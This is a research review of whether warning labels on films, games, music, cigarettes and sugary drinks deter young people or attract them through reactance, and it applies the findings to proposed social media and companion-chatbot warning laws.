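A label can also attract teenagers who feel no resentment, because someone who wants to see a violent film can use ratings to find one. Researchers have mostly studied this with the ratings and advisories on television programmes, films, music and games, which young people see while deciding what to watch, buy or play.

Researchers have tested two opposing hypotheses about warning labels. The forbidden-fruit hypothesis is that a label makes content more attractive. Under the tainted-fruit hypothesis, people take the label as a sign that the content is harmful, so they find it less attractive.

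Reactance could cause a forbidden-fruit effect, and so could scarcity. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) explain in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* that commodity theory predicts people value something more when it is hard to get. A simpler possibility is that the label helps people who like violence, sex or bad language find it.

Each explanation implies something different about who will respond. If reactance is the cause, a label that restricts people should attract them more than one that only describes the content, and people who hate being told what to do should respond most. If scarcity is the cause, a label should have no effect on people who can easily get the product anyway. If the label attracts people by informing them, it should attract only those who want that kind of content and make little difference to those who already know what it is like.

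### Early experiments with music, film and television

In 1992 a researcher named Simmons gave 65 British college students a list of nine rock albums. Those who learned that one album was the only one "declared legally obscene in Great Britain" ranked it higher than a control group did. This is a forbidden-fruit effect, but a legal declaration of obscenity is a much stronger message than a parental advisory.

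Peter Christenson tested the advisory itself in the same year. He showed 145 Americans aged 11 to 15 the covers of a hard rock album and a pop album, using the normal-sized "Parental Advisory" sticker for explicit lyrics. In a second study, he drew the young people's attention to the sticker. The label made the albums less attractive, which is known as a tainted-fruit effect. When the American Academy of Pediatrics (1996) called for labels describing the violence, sex, drugs and offensive language in music, it could cite only one study of advisory labels, apparently Christenson's.

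In a 2005 Gallup survey of 549 Americans aged 13 to 17, 74 per cent said a warning sticker on music did not affect whether they would buy it, 23 per cent said it made them less likely to, and 3 per cent said it made them more likely to. Some teenagers may not notice that a sticker attracts them, or may not want to admit it.

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found the opposite of Christenson's result in their 1996 experiments on television violence. College students read one-paragraph descriptions of invented television films, some with a warning in capital letters between asterisks. Wren summarizes the research in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. Warnings increased students' interest in violent films, especially if the warning came from the Surgeon General. The effect was particularly strong for students who scored high on a questionnaire about resisting instructions. Warnings also attracted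 students more than a plain statement that the film contained some violence.

The comparison between the warning and the plain statement is the best evidence for reactance in these experiments. The warning added "viewer discretion is advised", which does not describe the film any further. If students were only looking for violence, the plain statement should have appealed to them just as much. But they may have taken the advice as a sign that the violence was worse.

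Children's reactions depended on the exact label. For the National Television Violence Study, which the cable industry supported, Joanne Cantor and Harrison asked 297 children aged 5 to 14 to choose programmes from a viewing guide. Hamilton's *Who Will Rate the Ratings?* quotes their results. "Parental discretion advised" made boys, particularly older boys, more interested in a reality-action programme and had no effect on girls. "Viewer discretion advised" did not attract boys to police shows, and it put girls off them. Older boys were most interested in a film when it was rated PG-13 or R, the American film industry's labels for films that may not suit younger viewers. None of them chose it when it was rated G, for all ages.

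A year later Cantor, Harrison and Amy Nathanson tested six rating systems on 374 children aged 5 to 15. Only the film industry's age ratings attracted children to restricted programmes. They appealed most to older children, and also to younger ones who watched a lot of television and admitted to getting into fights. Education Week's *Media* (1997) reported that the content codes used by premium cable channels, such as V for violence, reduced children's interest in violent programmes. The cable industry paid for the study and had reason to welcome that result, but the comparison with the film ratings came from the same children choosing from similar listings.

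### What the pooled results show

In a 2003 meta-analysis, Bushman and Cantor pooled the results of 18 reports covering 70 samples and 5,519 people. On average, labels made programmes, films, games and music slightly more attractive (*d* = 0.12), but the effect went in opposite directions at different ages and also differed between males and females.

The last column of the table translates each group's effect size into how often a randomly chosen person who saw a label would be more interested in the product than a randomly chosen person who did not. If the label had no effect, this would happen in 50 of every 100 pairs. The figures assume that people's interest follows a bell curve.

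| Group | Average effect (*d*) | Pairs in 100 where the person who saw the label is keener |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.12 | 53 |
| Under 8 | −0.30 | 42 |
| 8 to 17 | 0.21 | 56 |
| Males, all ages | 0.25 | 57 |
| Females, all ages | About 0 | 50 |

For the age group most relevant to the social media laws, a label therefore raised the odds from 50 in 100 to 56 in 100. This effect is small, and most young people's interest would be much the same with or without a label. The figure averages both sexes, and the average effect on females of all ages was zero, so the effect on boys aged 8 to 17 was probably somewhat larger.

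Bushman and Cantor found that labels put off children under 8, attracted people from 8 to about 22, and put off older adults. Small children may trust a warning or fear what it describes, whereas older children have learned that films for little children are dull. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of media.

Sneegas and Plank (1998), in *Gender differences in pre-adolescent reactance to age-categorized television advisory labels*, also found the gap between boys and girls in a survey of 203 American fourth and fifth graders (roughly ages 9 to 11). Girls were more likely to prefer programmes rated for their age, and boys were more likely than girls to prefer programmes rated for older viewers. But the children were poor at telling the rating codes apart, so some of their choices may have depended more on which programmes they expected to like than on what the codes meant.

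### What audiences actually watched

The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly measured what people wanted to see or would choose from a list. Bushman and Cantor left out the audience records of real broadcasts. American television networks had attached warnings to a few of their films since the 1980s, so researchers could compare the audiences of films with and without warnings.

Hamilton (1994), in *Marketing Violence*, analysed 2,295 films that the networks showed in prime time between 1987 and 1993, of which 44 carried a warning. After adjusting for many other influences on audience size, he found that a warning cut the audience aged 2 to 11 by 14 per cent, or about 222,000 children. The warnings did not change the number of teenagers or adults who watched.

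Hamilton attributed the drop in young children's viewing to parents who saw the warning and changed the channel. In a laboratory experiment he cites, 70 pairs of parents and children strongly avoided programmes with the advisory "Contains some violence. Parental discretion advised." Parents of younger children were especially likely to call such programmes unsuitable. So the drop does not show that young children found the films less attractive, and they may well have wanted to see them more.

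The result for teenagers is harder to explain. They may have ignored the warnings, or the warnings may have drawn in some teenagers while parents stopped others. With only 44 films carrying a warning, Hamilton could not have ruled out a small change. But if warnings had attracted large numbers of teenagers to violent films, the audience records should have shown it.

Lee and Chan-Olmsted (1994), in *Television Violence Advisories*, also used audience records, from 1991 to 1994, but concluded that advisories did not seem to deter children or teenagers. They compared programmes that carried advisories with the average for action and adventure programmes, and acknowledged that a programme's popularity and the competition on other channels could have affected their results. Hamilton adjusted for more of these influences, so his estimate for young children is more convincing. Advisories did not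 clearly increase the number of teenagers watching in either analysis.

### Later experiments and a more realistic test

Experiments after 2003 at first supported the forbidden-fruit hypothesis. In 2006 Bushman published an experiment in which 900 people aged 9 to 77 read short descriptions of invented television films. A warning made the violent films more attractive than an information label or no label did. Bushman put no labels on films without violence, so the experiment could not show whether a warning would also attract people to something less exciting.

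In the Netherlands, Marije Nije Bijvank, Elly Konijn, Bushman and colleagues tested video game labels on 310 young people aged 7 to 17. They read descriptions of 12 games, half of them violent, with the age or content symbols that appear on European packaging, and rated how much they wanted to play each one. Games were more attractive when the label showed a higher age. According to Fox News' *Study Kids Drawn to Restricted Video Games*, Konijn told Reuters that even children aged 7 and 8 showed this pattern, and that symbols for violence appealed more to young people with high trait reactance.

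The Dutch result became part of the debate, for example in The New Republic's *Violent Video Games and the Supreme Court's Ruling*, over a law that would have kept children from buying the most violent games and required an "18" label on the box. Even girls of 7 and 8 in the experiment preferred the games with stricter labels, which does not fit neatly with the meta-analysis, where labels put off children under 8 and on average had no effect on females.

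Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof thought the materials used in such experiments might explain the results. A participant who reads one paragraph about an unknown film, next to a warning in capital letters, has little besides the warning to judge the film by. On a real DVD, the label is a small symbol beside a picture, a title and a description. Of the experiments they reviewed, only Christenson's used real packaging with normal-sized labels, and he found that the label put young people off.

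They therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of real DVDs or games on a laptop. They had picked titles that few young people knew and that could plausibly have had any age rating. A computer assigned each pupil at random to see covers with no age symbol or a symbol for all ages, 12 or 16, and with or without a set of three symbols for violence, sex and bad language. Each cover stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Pupils then answered four questions about how appealing it was, on a scale of 1 to 10.

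Age symbols made no difference to average appeal, which was 6.00 without one, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough for the product, and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. Content symbols lowered appeal slightly, from 6.08 to 5.94, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in seventeen. The drop came from the 9- to 11-year-olds, who rated covers with content symbols at 6.12 and covers without them at 6.45. Among 13- to 15-year-olds the averages were 5.61 and 5.56, a difference chance could easily explain.

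The researchers then looked only at the 270 pupils who scored above the middle of the sample on both reactance and sensation seeking (the taste for excitement and risk). Neither kind of symbol had a detectable effect on them. In the Dutch game experiment three years earlier, by contrast, the most reactant participants had responded most strongly.

This is good evidence against a general forbidden-fruit effect, but it is weaker for teenagers than it appears. Gosselt and colleagues calculated that their experiment had a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the *d* of 0.21 that Bushman and Cantor's meta-analysis found for young people. However, they appear to have entered 0.21 as *f*, a different measure of effect size, which is half of *d* when two equal groups are compared. If so, 99.9 per cent is their chance of detecting an effect twice as large as the one in the meta-analysis.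 The chance of detecting a *d* of 0.21 between two halves of the whole sample would be about 77 per cent, and among the 335 older pupils alone it would be about 50 per cent.

For the whole sample, the published figures imply that the content symbols had an effect of about −0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.30 to zero. That interval excludes the attraction of 0.21 that the meta-analysis would predict. For the 13- to 15-year-olds, the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.25, so the symbols could have attracted them as much as the meta-analysis would predict, had no effect, or deterred them slightly. The interval for the 270 most rebellious and thrill-seeking pupils also extends to about 0.21.

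Older pupils may also have overlooked the small symbols, although the younger ones must have noticed them, since the symbols changed their ratings. Each pupil judged the covers alone, so the experiment could not test whether a 14-year-old might care more about an "18" symbol when friends are comparing what they have played.

A smaller Belgian experiment found that labels can still attract teenagers when the packaging looks realistic. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, showed 41 people pairs of invented but convincing game covers and asked which game they would rather buy or play. Each person made 240 choices. The 20 participants under 18 chose covers with a label about 1.4 more times per 20 appearances than covers without one. The 21 adults showed no preference.

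The cover art mattered far more. Participants of all ages chose covers with dark, violent-looking pictures about eight more times in 20 than covers with gentle pictures, such as a panda pushing a soap bubble. So Gosselt and colleagues were probably right that a label has less influence when people have something better to judge by, though it still has some. The Belgian result comes from only 20 teenagers, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

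Research on parents' rules offers some indirect support for reactance. *Restrictive mediation and unintended effects* (2015), a study of US adolescents, linked parents' restrictions on media to teenagers' attitudes towards the restricted content and to watching it with friends. Reactance accounted for both links. But a parent's ban on a programme restricts a teenager far more than a symbol on a box does.

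### Resistance or a signpost

Bushman and Cantor doubted that reactance could fully explain their pooled results. They suggested a simpler explanation: "Ratings may serve as a convenient way to find such [mature] content" (quoted by Decock and Van Looy). On this view, a teenager who picks the film with the violence warning is using the label as intended, to learn what is in the film, rather than defying anyone. She wants the violence that the label was meant to steer her away from.

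Several of the results fit this explanation better than reactance. Labels that only describe content, such as a symbol for violence, have attracted people too, although they forbid nothing. Decock and Van Looy found that age and content labels attracted teenagers about equally, whereas reactance theory would predict a stronger response to the age label. In the meta-analysis, labels attracted people until about age 22, several years after anyone could stop them from seeing a film. In the Belgian experiment, labels made the gentle-looking games more popular but not the dark ones, as one would expect if people use a label to learn what the picture has not shown them.

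Other results are hard to explain by information alone. If children were just looking for violence, the cable channels' code for violence should have attracted them more than an age rating, but it had the opposite effect. Bushman and Stack's students preferred the film with the warning to the one with the plain description. Decock and Van Looy rejected the idea that labels work only by promising exciting content, because adults should then have responded too.

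An age rating can also be informative, which makes the two explanations difficult to separate. Children learn from experience that R-rated films tend to have more violence and sex than G-rated ones, so an R may be a better guide to an exciting film than a code they rarely see. The Belgian researchers' invented skull-and-bones label looked more alarming than the official symbols but had no significant effect on people's choices, perhaps because nobody had learned what kind of game it went with.

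When a warning label attracts children, it probably does so both by describing the content and by provoking resistance, in proportions that vary with the label and the child. The difference matters for a law that requires warnings, because a description will attract only those who want that content, whereas resistance could make almost anything more attractive.

### From a film rating to a warning on an app

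The required social media warnings describe effects that hardly anyone wants. Violence is part of the appeal of many films and games, but teenagers do not use social media to become depressed. A label that links social media to anxiety and poor sleep is therefore a poor advertisement for it. The nearest comparison may be the heart-disease warning in Bushman's cream cheese experiment, which did not make students want the full-fat cheese more than no label did.

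Teenagers may still resist the warnings. New York and California have chosen the Surgeon General as their source, and in Bushman and Stack's experiments, warnings from that source made college students most interested in violent films. The experiments don't show that citing the Surgeon General would make teenagers more interested in Instagram, but they suggest that legislators should not assume an official source makes a warning more effective.

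Most teenagers who see the label will already know the product well. Ratings matter most to people choosing between things they have not seen, and the young people in these experiments were judging unfamiliar games and films. A 15-year-old who has used TikTok every day for two years knows far more about it than a ten-second message can tell her, so the label would have to change an established opinion to make the app more or less attractive to her. The label could have more influence on a younger child who has not yet joined, though she has probably heard a lot about the app from friends.

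A film rating is also useful to thrill-seekers because it singles out some films. In the 1995–96 television season, only 5 per cent of programmes with violence carried an advisory, according to Hamilton, so an advisory made a programme stand out. If every major platform shows the same warning, a teenager cannot use it to find the most exciting one. Screens that blur an individual post until the viewer taps through are more like film ratings because they single out particular posts.

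Because the New York and California laws exempt adults, an account without warnings could become a mark of adulthood, much as watching an R-rated film is. Some teenagers might then try harder to pass as adults, and those who succeeded would lose any other protections the platform gives minors. Nobody has tested this. Teenagers already have plenty of reasons to lie about their age online, and avoiding the labels would save them little time.

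California's disclosure that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is the message most like a film rating among those these laws require. It resembles the PG-13 notice, which cautions parents that some material may be inappropriate for children under 13 and attracted older children in Cantor's experiments. A 13-year-old who has never used a companion app could take the disclosure as a hint that the chatbot will talk about sex or romance, which, unlike depression, many 13-year-olds are curious about.

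A more specific disclosure might reduce or increase this curiosity. The cable channels' content codes made American children less interested in violent programmes, but the Dutch symbols for violence made games more attractive. Neither experiment involved a chatbot.

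## How health warnings on cigarettes and sugary drinks change behaviour

Murthy and the state legislators cited cigarette warnings as the precedent for labels on social media. The United States has required warnings on cigarette packs since 1966, and researchers have studied them far more closely than most other health warnings.

Most recent research concerns picture warnings. More than 120 countries require cigarette packs to carry pictures of what smoking can do to the body, such as a gangrenous foot or throat cancer. Congress ordered pictures for American packs in 2009, but tobacco companies sued, and a federal court rejected the first set. The court said that the FDA had "not provided a shred of evidence" that pictures reduce smoking, as Brewer, Hall and colleagues recount in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016).

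Researchers have mostly compared cigarette packs that show pictures with packs that carry only text. These trials measure what a picture adds, so they can't show how well text works without one. Legislators considering a social media label need to know the effect of text alone, because the state laws require text.

### The steps between seeing a warning and quitting

*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) sets out a sequence by which a warning might work. A smoker notices it, reacts with thoughts and feelings, comes to think worse of smoking, intends to quit, and finally smokes less or stops. Talking about the warning with friends and family may help at several points. The sequence leaves out perceived effectiveness because there is no evidence that people must think a warning is effective for it to work on them.

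They then pooled 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants in 16 countries, that compared pictures with text. Pictures attracted more attention (*d* = 0.79) and provoked more fear, disgust and similar emotions (*d* = 0.54). People who saw them also thought more about the content and had stronger intentions to quit (*d* = 0.54). But pictures made almost no difference to how likely people thought smoking was to harm them (*d* = 0.02) or to how much of the text they remembered. Pictures also provoked more reactance (*d* = 0.50).

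These figures mostly reflect immediate reactions. In 36 of the 37 experiments, researchers questioned participants straight after they had seen the warnings, and in most of them each warning appeared only once. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a rough guide to any particular warning. Only one experiment measured smoking itself. Its 56 smokers saw one warning a week for four weeks. The researchers found no effect from pictures, but with so few participants they could have detected only a very large one.

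A picture can distract people from a written warning and still influence them. In an experiment by the marketing researcher Jeremy Kees and others, more graphic pictures made people remember less of the warning's text but strengthened smokers' intentions to quit. The smokers' fear accounted for their stronger intentions.

### Four weeks with a picture on the pack

Brewer and colleagues followed smokers through most of the sequence. They recruited 2,149 adults in California and North Carolina, who brought an eight-day supply of cigarettes to the researchers each week. Staff stuck a label on every pack. Half of the smokers got a picture with text that covered the top half of the front and back. The rest got one of the Surgeon General's existing text warnings, on the side of the pack where such a warning already was. Someone who smokes a pack a day might see the label about 600 times in a month.

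Over the four weeks, 40 per cent of the smokers with picture warnings tried to quit, meaning they stopped for at least a day because they wanted to give up, compared with 34 per cent of those with text warnings. At the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8 per cent of the text group. The effect on going a week without smoking is less certain than the effect on attempts to quit, since the 95 per cent interval for its odds ratio runs from 1.02, which is almost no effect, to 2.29.

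The table sets this trial beside the pooled experiments. Dividing the trial's differences between averages by the standard deviation gives approximate values of *d*.

| Step | Noar and colleagues, usually after one viewing (*d*) | Brewer and colleagues, after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the warning | 0.79 | No figure |
| Fear, disgust and other negative emotion | 0.54 | *d* about 0.58 |
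| Thinking about the warning | 1.70 | *d* about 0.55 |
| Thinking about the harms of smoking | Included in the figure above | *d* about 0.13 |
| Believing that harm is likely | 0.02 | *d* about 0.03 |
| Intending to quit | 0.54 | *d* about 0.16 |
| Forgoing a cigarette | No figure | 2.7 times in the past week, against 2.5 |
| Trying to quit | No figure | 40%, against 34% |
| Not smoking for a week | No figure | 5.7%, against 3.8% |

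The pictures upset smokers about as much on their own packs as on a researcher's screen, but their effect on intentions was less than a third as large on the packs. Although the two figures come from different people and different warnings, the gap suggests that measuring intentions after one viewing, as many studies of social media labels do, will overstate what a warning does in daily life.

The trial also suggests that a warning can change behaviour without teaching people anything new. Smokers in both groups rated their risk of harm at 3.4 on a five-point scale. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior*, a press release about a later analysis of the trial, attributes the effect to the pictures being upsetting and memorable. This weakens Rodgers's objection to social media labels, that teenagers already know the risks. Smokers also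 knew the risks of smoking, and an upsetting reminder still led some of them to try to stop.

The pictures may not explain all of this, because the picture labels were also bigger, sat on the front of the pack and used different sentences, and any of these changes could have helped. Smokers reported their own quit attempts, and those who had guessed the purpose of the study may have exaggerated. The study had no group without warnings, and four weeks is too short to tell whether people stayed off cigarettes. Some evidence suggests that pack warnings lose part of their effect over the years.

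### When smokers' thoughts changed but their smoking did not

The usual counter-example is the San Diego trial that Ratnam cites, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021). Its 357 participants smoked every day and were not ready to quit, much as most teenagers who will see a social media label have no plan to give up the app.

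For three months the participants bought their cigarettes through the study's website. One group received ordinary American packs, another received packs with Australian warning pictures, and the third received packs in the same unappealing olive colour, with the Surgeon General's text but no branding or picture. The researchers texted all of them twice a day to ask about their last cigarettes.

Smokers whose packs had the pictures came to enjoy their cigarettes almost half a standard deviation less than smokers with ordinary packs. They also thought about quitting more often (by 0.55 standard deviations) and thought somewhat more about how smoking affects health. The plain olive packs changed neither enjoyment nor thoughts of quitting, which suggests that the pictures, rather than the missing branding, caused these effects.

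None of this led to a clear difference in how much people smoked. All three groups were smoking about two fewer cigarettes a day by the end, perhaps because the researchers kept asking about their smoking. The picture group cut down by only 0.2 more cigarettes a day than the group with ordinary packs. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no clear difference either. After three months, 5.5 per cent of the picture group had not smoked for 30 days, against 4.7 per cent of those with ordinary packs.

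These results conflict with Brewer's less than they seem to. Only 16 people in the whole San Diego trial had stopped smoking for 30 days. The interval for the odds ratio between the picture group and the ordinary group runs from 0.32 to 3.79, so the pictures could have cut the odds of quitting by two thirds or nearly quadrupled them. Brewer and colleagues' estimate for a week without smoking, 1.53, is inside that range. The San Diego trial is more informative about how many cigarettes people smoked, because its interval rules out a reduction of more than about two a day out of twelve. Many participants also smoked other cigarettes, and only about 60 per cent of those who received the specially made packs got more than half of their cigarettes from them.

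Together, the two trials support a small effect on attempts to quit among a broad group of smokers. They give no good evidence that pictures reduce cigarette use among people who want to keep smoking. Pictures may strongly increase these people's thoughts of quitting without changing their behaviour, at least for three months.

### A comparison with no warning

A trial of warnings on small cigars is more relevant to social media labels. Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, assigned 1,029 American adults who smoked these products to three groups. For three weeks, one group looked at mock cigar packs with picture warnings six days a week. A second group saw the same packs with the FDA's text warnings. The third saw no packs and only answered the daily questions about smoking.

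By the end, the picture group had the strongest intentions to quit, at 2.9 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the text group and 2.6 for the group that saw no warning. Roughly 40 per cent of the picture group reported trying to quit in the past week, compared with roughly 30 per cent of each of the others. But the picture group had started higher, at 24 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the text group and 16 per cent for the no-warning group. Quit attempts rose more in the picture group than in the text group, but not significantly more than in the no-warning group. The picture group did forgo cigars more often than either of the others.

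The comparison between the text group and the no-warning group matters most for a text-only law. The two groups ended up with similar intentions and quit attempts. The text group scored slightly lower on the four measures of forgoing a cigar or putting one out early, but chance could easily explain the differences. The text warnings therefore neither worked nor clearly backfired.

Two features of the trial make that result less discouraging for supporters of labels. Participants in every group said they had seen a warning on a cigar pack most of the time in the month before, so even the no-warning group was already familiar with the message. The researchers also asked participants about their smoking every day, which made them think about it and may have had some of the effect of a warning. Quit attempts rose in all three groups.

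### Whether resistance undoes the benefit

Picture warnings provoke more reactance than text warnings, but in Brewer and colleagues' trial they still increased attempts to quit. Because smokers were randomly assigned to the warnings, this is good evidence that reactance did not cancel the benefit on average, though it may have reduced it.

Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2017), in *Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk*, used data from the same 2,149 smokers to estimate by how much. Right after the smokers first saw their assigned warning, the researchers asked how scared, sad, disgusted, regretful and on edge it made them feel. They measured reactance by asking whether the warning was annoying, whether it was trying to manipulate them and whether it overstated the health effect. Four weeks later, they asked the smokers about their intentions to quit.

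The researchers then split the effect of the pictures into separate paths. On a standardised scale, the link between pictures and negative emotion was 0.40, and the link between emotion and the later intention to quit was 0.41. Multiplying the two gives an effect through emotion of 0.16. For reactance, the links were 0.25 and −0.17, which gives −0.04. Reactance therefore offset about a quarter of the increase in intention to quit that came through emotion.

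The same analysis may explain why the pictures didn't change how risky people thought smoking was. Smokers who were more upset by the warning rated the risk higher, and those who resisted it rated the risk lower, so the two would roughly cancel out in the average.

The split depends on an assumption that the trial could not test, because the researchers randomly assigned the pictures but not the anger or fear that smokers felt. Smokers who don't intend to quit may find a warning overblown for that reason, and their resistance would then be a sign of low motivation rather than a cause of it. In that case, Hall and colleagues' estimate of the damage could be too high.

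A larger survey found no harm from smokers' anger at warnings. Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (*Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, 2016) followed 4,072 adult smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States, questioning them every four months. The researchers showed smokers the warnings then on packs in their country and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how angry, annoyed and irritated they felt. The researchers expected angrier smokers to read the warnings less, avoid them more, skip fewer cigarettes because of them and make fewer attempts to quit.

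Only the prediction about avoidance held up clearly. For each extra point of anger, smokers had 26 per cent higher odds of avoiding the warnings, for example by covering them or using a cigarette case. But they also had 13 per cent higher odds of having skipped a cigarette because of a warning, and about 3 or 4 per cent higher odds of trying to quit in the following four months. Of the smokers who avoided the warnings, 59 per cent tried to quit, compared with 36 per cent of the rest.

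The American results are especially relevant to social media because American packs had only text. American smokers were the least angry of the four groups, averaging 3.1 out of 7, compared with 3.9 in Australia, where packs had pictures. Angrier American smokers read the warnings more often and thought more about the health risks. In the other three countries, anger made little difference to either.

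Anger may therefore be a sign that a warning has affected the smoker. People rarely get irritated by a message they haven't noticed, and someone already worried about smoking has more reason to hide the pack. But this is only one reading of the survey, and angrier smokers may have differed from calmer ones in many ways. The link between anger and quitting was also tiny, and it disappeared once Cho and colleagues accounted for avoiding warnings or for skipping cigarettes.

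The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Cho and colleagues based their reactance score on anger, annoyance and irritation. They asked separately whether the warnings threatened people's freedom or tried to manipulate them, and adding those answers to the score did not change the results. Unlike Hall and colleagues, they did not ask whether the warnings were overblown, which is a judgement about whether to believe them. A smoker who thinks a warning is exaggerated has a reason to ignore it, but a smoker can also be annoyed by a warning because it is true. If this explains the disagreement, the dangerous kind of resistance to a social media label would be disbelief, and researchers would learn little from a teenager's annoyance at the label.

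These averages could still mask a harm limited to the most rebellious smokers. Brewer and colleagues found no demographic group in which the pictures failed, but they did not report the effect separately for people with high trait reactance. In an experiment with young adult smokers cited by Cho and colleagues, trait reactance made no difference to how the pictures affected smokers' intentions.

### Teenagers and cigarette warnings

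All of these trials recruited adults, most of whom had smoked for years. A label meant for teenagers has to work on people who have not started smoking, or who started recently and do not think of themselves as smokers. Only four of the 37 experiments that Noar and colleagues pooled studied adolescents alone.

In *Non-Smoking Male Adolescents' Reactions to Cigarette Warnings*, Pepper, Cameron and colleagues (2013) showed one of four warnings to each of 386 non-smoking American boys aged 11 to 17. The text was about either addiction or fatal lung cancer, with or without a picture. The boys looked at the screen for a median of 14 seconds, not much longer than New York's daily social media label will last.

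Adding pictures to the warnings made no difference. On average, boys who read about lung cancer rated how much the warning discouraged them at 4.3 out of 5 when it was text alone and 4.2 when it had a picture. Pepper and colleagues suggest that their pictures, a man behind prison bars made of cigarettes and a man on a ventilator, were too mild. Images of diseased body parts tend to have more effect. They also mention an earlier experiment in which text alone reduced non-smoking American teenagers' intentions to smoke more than pictures did, while pictures worked better on Canadians, who were used to them.

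The topic mattered much more. Sixty per cent of the boys who read about lung cancer said it discouraged them "very much", compared with 34 per cent of those who read about addiction. Yet the boys thought addiction was more likely and found it easier to imagine. If teenagers think about apps the same way, a label about addictive design would discourage them less than one that names an illness.

The experiment could not have detected a backfire. It had no group without a warning, and the boys rated how much the warning discouraged them on a scale from "not at all" to "very much", so they could not report that it had made them curious about smoking.

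Korean school surveys cover far more teenagers but are weaker evidence of cause and effect. South Korea put pictures on cigarette packs in December 2016. Hwang and Cho (2020), in *The association between new graphic health warning labels on tobacco products*, analysed answers that 62,276 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) gave about six months later. Sixty-nine per cent had seen a picture warning in the previous month. Those pupils also reported whether the warning had made them think that smoking was harmful and that they should not smoke.

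More than 90 per cent of the seventh-grade boys said yes to each question, but only about 70 per cent of the twelfth-grade boys did. Girls showed a similar but smaller decline. Pupils who smoked were much less likely to say yes than those who did not. On one question, 48 per cent of boys who smoked said yes, compared with 86 per cent of non-smokers.

The decline with age fits Grandpre's finding that older pupils resist anti-smoking messages more, but older pupils may instead have seen the warnings more often or be less inclined to give the answer an adult wants. A twelve-year-old who already thinks smoking is disgusting may say that a warning made her think so. Like the boys in the American experiment, the pupils had no way to report that a warning had made smoking more attractive.

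A second analysis of the same Korean national survey, *Association Between Graphic Health Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs and Smoking Cessation* (Joo, Joo and colleagues, 2022), used data from 2017 to 2019 on 11,142 pupils aged 12 to 18 who had used cigarettes, e-cigarettes or heated tobacco. Among the boys, 72 per cent of those who had seen a picture warning had tried to quit, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. The girls' figures were nearly identical. After adjustment for age, amount smoked and other factors, pupils of both sexes who had seen a warning had about 70 per cent higher odds of having tried to quit.

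The survey questions make it hard to tell whether the warnings led to attempts to quit. They covered warnings seen in the past 30 days and attempts to quit in the past 12 months, so many of the attempts could have come first. A teenager who is trying to stop may also notice warnings more. The analysis also doesn't explain why 14 per cent of the boys, all of whom had used tobacco, hadn't seen a picture that the law required on every pack.

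Some pupils had seen a warning but said it never made them think they should not smoke. Their odds of having tried to quit were about the same as for pupils who had seen no warning. If the pictures had backfired by hardening the attitudes of teenagers who rejected them, these pupils should have tried to quit less often. This is evidence against a backfire, though it is weak for the same reasons as the rest of the survey.

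Removing a product from display may be riskier than putting a warning on it. Wong, Setodji and colleagues (2025), in *How does removing menthol tobacco product displays … affect adolescents' cigarette smoking intentions?*, report an experiment in the StoreLab, a replica convenience store run by the research institute RAND. They sent 230 people aged 11 to 20 to shop there and varied which tobacco products were on display behind the till. When no menthol or sweet flavours were on display, participants were about 14 percentage points more likely to report some intention to smoke menthol cigarettes than when all products were shown (95 per cent interval: 3 to 24 points).

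The experiment tested restriction rather than warnings. It resembles the case of the Miami residents who came to rate phosphate detergent more highly after the ban. Wong and colleagues did not test whether participants felt their freedom was threatened. Participants who shopped in the restricted store were more inclined to believe that their friends approved of menthol cigarettes, but this belief explained only about an eighth of the effect.

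### Teenagers choosing drinks

Researchers have observed teenagers' choices more directly with sugary drinks than with cigarettes, because shops cannot sell cigarettes to them. *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters* (Chacón, Barnoya and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 2,202 American adolescents chose a drink. Some saw labels about the health risks of drinking too many sugary drinks. Between 61 and 65 per cent of those who saw a warning chose a sugary drink, depending on the label, compared with 77 per cent of the control group.

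That drop of 12 to 16 percentage points is some of the best evidence against the idea that health warnings generally backfire on teenagers. The adolescents were the right age, the researchers assigned them at random, and the outcome was a choice, whereas most studies measure only opinions about the label. However, the choice was hypothetical. Teenagers can pick a picture of water without having to drink it, and those who have just read a health warning can easily tell which answer looks sensible.

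Chacón and colleagues also describe a smaller German experiment with 404 participants, in which warnings about sugar and caffeine reduced adolescents' intentions to buy the drinks, especially among the younger ones. The warnings worked less well next to advertising, such as a picture of the product, and a social media label will similarly have to compete with the feed behind it.

Chacón and colleagues tested warnings in the cafeterias of three private secondary schools in Guatemala City. For four weeks, research assistants stood at the tills and recorded everything that pupils aged 12 to 18 bought. Then the researchers hung a poster beside the counter in each school for another four weeks. All the posters showed the same twelve drinks with their calories. In two schools, the poster also marked the six sugary drinks with an octagon reading "high in sugar", under the instruction "Avoid these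 beverages because they are high in sugar". It marked the other six with a tick and recommended them. The third school's poster added only that the cafeteria sold these drinks.

The researchers compared the change in the two warned schools with the change in the school that had a neutral poster. Relative to that school, the odds that a pupil would buy a sugary drink fell by about a third. Pupils bought about 67 millilitres less sugary drink per purchase on average, from a starting point of about 316. The odds of buying a drink with little or no sugar rose by about half.

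The result is interesting for reactance theory because "Avoid these beverages" is an order, and it came from adults in a school, where teenagers should have been especially likely to rebel. If some did, more of their classmates complied. The poster also named an acceptable alternative at the same counter, the condition under which Bushman thought warnings work best.

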